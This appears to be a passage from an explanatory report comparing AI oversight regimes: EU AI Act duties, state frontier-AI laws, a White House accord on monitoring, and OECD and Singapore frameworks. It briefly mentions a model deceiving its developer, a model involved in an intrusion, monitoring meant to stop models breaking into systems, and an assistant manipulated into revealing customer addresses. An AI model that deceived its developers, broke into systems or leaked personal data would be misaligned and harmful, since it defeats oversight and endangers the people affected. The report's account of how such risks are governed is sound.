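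Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and tell the firms that build on them about their abilities and limits. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities could cause harm across the EU, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

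A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out steps for meeting these general duties. A developer that has signed it sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end. The code also provides for monitoring after release and for independent outside evaluators.

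Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the underlying duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate. A company that follows an adequate code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but is not automatically presumed to have complied.

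The retailer benefits indirectly, because a developer must describe a model's limits to the firms that build on it. A provider of a high-risk system will have a stronger claim on its suppliers from December 2027, when it and each supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The rule exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. A small provider could use it to ask what changed in the latest model version, but would still need someone with the expertise to understand the answer.

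### Who enforces the Act, and how it treats small firms

Applications built on the same model may have different regulators. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT and most other applications whose provider also developed the underlying model, along with AI built into very large platforms and search engines. A national authority supervises the retailer's assistant, even if it uses the same model as ChatGPT. If the model had a fault, shoppers might report it to the national authority while the AI Office investigated the developer.

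The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its records and appoint independent auditors. It can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day that a company resists an inspection. Companies cannot negotiate away these powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI agreed the terms for their embedded evaluators. The powers cover compliance with the AI Act, so they do not give the office a general right to examine whatever a company does during training. If a national authority asks the office to look into a company, it has four months to say whether it will act.

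Small and medium-sized firms may submit simpler technical documents and face lower maximum fines. The 2026 amendments extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A mid-sized furniture retailer could easily qualify and would have less paperwork, but it would still need someone who can read logs.

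The Act does impose one duty concerning skills, which applies to even the smallest business: deployers of any AI system must take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. The original wording required them to ensure, as far as they could, that this understanding was sufficient. After firms complained that the rule did not suit everyone, it was amended and no longer requires any particular level. The three-person business could probably comply by giving its staff a short course, and still have nobody able to tell whether its assistant was leaking addresses.

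### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, AI-specific duties come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws use much the same definitions and thresholds. They differ most in how fast a developer must report an incident and whether anyone audits the developer.

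The table also describes two California measures on auditors from the 2025–26 legislative session, as introduced in 2025. Legislators later amended both, so a company should check the final texts before relying on either.

| Measure | Incident deadline | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | No compulsory audit |
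| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, to the state | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315, with disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Annual independent audit for the largest developers |
| California SB 813, as introduced | None | Private bodies approved by the state could certify AI models |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | None | AI auditors would have to enrol with the state |

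Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois gives developers only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable public safety authority if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. California has a similar rule.

A short deadline speeds up reporting but not detection. Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If this rule had covered the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI might have counted from its own alert, which came eight days after the intrusion began. A regulator might have wanted to count from the warning signs in May, but there was no intrusion to report then.

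The rule might not have covered the intrusion. California's law defines a critical safety incident as one involving death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Stolen credentials do not clearly fit any of these categories, and a leaked address or a false refund promise fits none of them.

### The Illinois audit

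Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Illinois law, including whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor has less to test if the commitments in that framework are vague.

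Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This rule could affect a firm like Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, if Illinois interprets "financial interest" broadly. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The public gets only this summary, while the state can obtain the full report on request.

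Large developers must also send Illinois a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A law limited to released products would not cover models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Because developers write these summaries themselves, the summaries cannot include dangers the developers have not noticed.

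Federal rules could replace some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process in which the state designates federal requirements that are at least as strict, and a developer could then comply with those instead. The federal requirement must be substantially equivalent, so a voluntary promise is unlikely to count.

The three laws have little effect on a small deployer like the retailer, which trains no frontier model and earns nothing from one. The retailer may benefit if an audit leads its supplier to fix a fault, but these audits concern catastrophic risks, and an auditor has no reason to ask about refund terms. Illinois must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the retailer's staff could report them, though almost nothing they see at work would qualify.

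### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company committed itself to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

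1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

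A company may install a monitor and never find out whether it works. The second and third layers address this common weakness. A team assigned to check the monitor might have followed up on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May, if it had heard about them and had been able to halt a test.

The four commitments set no deadline for reporting incidents and do not require the auditor's findings to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or test method. One company could commission a standing team with access to training records, another could pay for a two-week document check, and both could claim to have complied. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might make the audits more consistent.

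*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. This describes enforcement fairly, since the president has no penalty for a company that ignores the accord. But a public promise can gain legal force indirectly. California is already suing OpenAI, claiming that the company misled the public about its safety practices, and a signatory that neglected its four layers could face a similar claim. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

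The accord's reach is limited even among developers. Of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI signed, but DeepSeek and Mistral did not. If the retailer downloads an open-weight model from either of those two, it gets no benefit from the accord. If it buys access from a signatory, it may get a better-monitored model, but nobody will check the retailer's own application.

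### The OECD's reporting framework

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release as well as before. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework to show how companies follow the code. All participants answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, test systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

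Evasive answers are easier to spot when every developer answers the same questions. A buyer can see, for example, that one developer describes who reads its alarms while another writes only that it takes safety seriously. The free-form safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were much harder to compare.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several Japanese technology companies and a few much smaller organisations. The OECD's analysis of their answers found that they used a wide range of methods to assess risk. Apart from some of the large technology companies, few used technical tools to mark AI-generated content, which is consistent with other assessments that found uneven skills.

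The organisations describe their own practices, and a company that does little monitoring can decline to take part. Answers from twenty volunteers are therefore weak evidence about the many developers that did not respond. The framework also focuses on developers of advanced systems, so a furniture shop would have little to report. The shop could use the published answers to choose a supplier, and put the questions on monitoring and incidents directly to any supplier that had not taken part.

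### Stepwise review before and after release

An older proposal goes further than any of these commitments. The World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) sets out 30 recommendations agreed on by more than 100 researchers, executives and officials who met in San Francisco in April 2023. The thirteenth is that governments and businesses should review AI models and products step by step, both before and after release, as regulators do with medicines and cars. An independent auditor or an international agency would oversee the process to keep evaluations uniform and monitoring continuous, and certificates or licences could support it.

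The comparison with medicines is partly helpful. Drug companies test a medicine on small groups before large ones, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval because some are too rare to appear in a trial. A live assistant needs monitoring for the same reason. But a medicine's contents stay the same from month to month, whereas the retailer may rewrite its assistant's instructions and receive a new model version within days. A reviewer would have to decide which changes needed a fresh review, and the recommendation, which is one short paragraph, includes no rule for this.

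It also does not estimate the cost. If each application took 50 to 100 hours to test, as was typical in Singapore's assurance pilot, testing 100,000 applications once would occupy roughly 3,000 to 6,000 testers for a year. An agency would have to concentrate on the riskiest applications and leave the rest to cheaper checks.

The recommendation covers products as well as models, so in principle it would apply to the small deployers that most laws leave out. But a compulsory licence might force the three-person business to close its assistant, unless someone else paid for the review or the business could buy an application that was already certified. The Forum's later Presidio AI Framework does not create such an overseer.

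### NIST, the United Nations and Singapore

NIST has so far offered research questions rather than rules for monitoring live systems. Rao and colleagues leave several questions open, including whether the level of risk should determine how much monitoring a system gets, and how to reduce the burden on customers and end users. The second question matters more to small businesses. A three-person business would have no use for a standard that called for every deployer to build its own logs and graders, but it could benefit immediately if the standard called for hosts to supply them. NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, and nobody inspects the firms that claim to follow it.

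In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or demand an incident report. In 2024 a UN advisory body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet, although it thought that more serious risks might eventually justify an institution with powers to monitor and enforce. The UN therefore does not have the kind of agency that the Forum imagined. Its work might reach small deployers through training programmes or shared standards, but only after governments had paid for them.

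Singapore's approach is the closest fit for a firm without specialists. Its 2024 governance framework for generative AI recommends incident reporting and outside testing but requires neither. The government has since added practical help through its starter kit and assurance sandbox, and it plans to certify testers. Nobody checks deployers that ignore these measures.

A willing business could begin with the starter kit. In an afternoon, the owner of the three-person business could write the smallest set of questions the kit recommends, because she knows her returns policy better than any AI specialist does. She would still need help testing whether a persuasive stranger could get the assistant to reveal an address.
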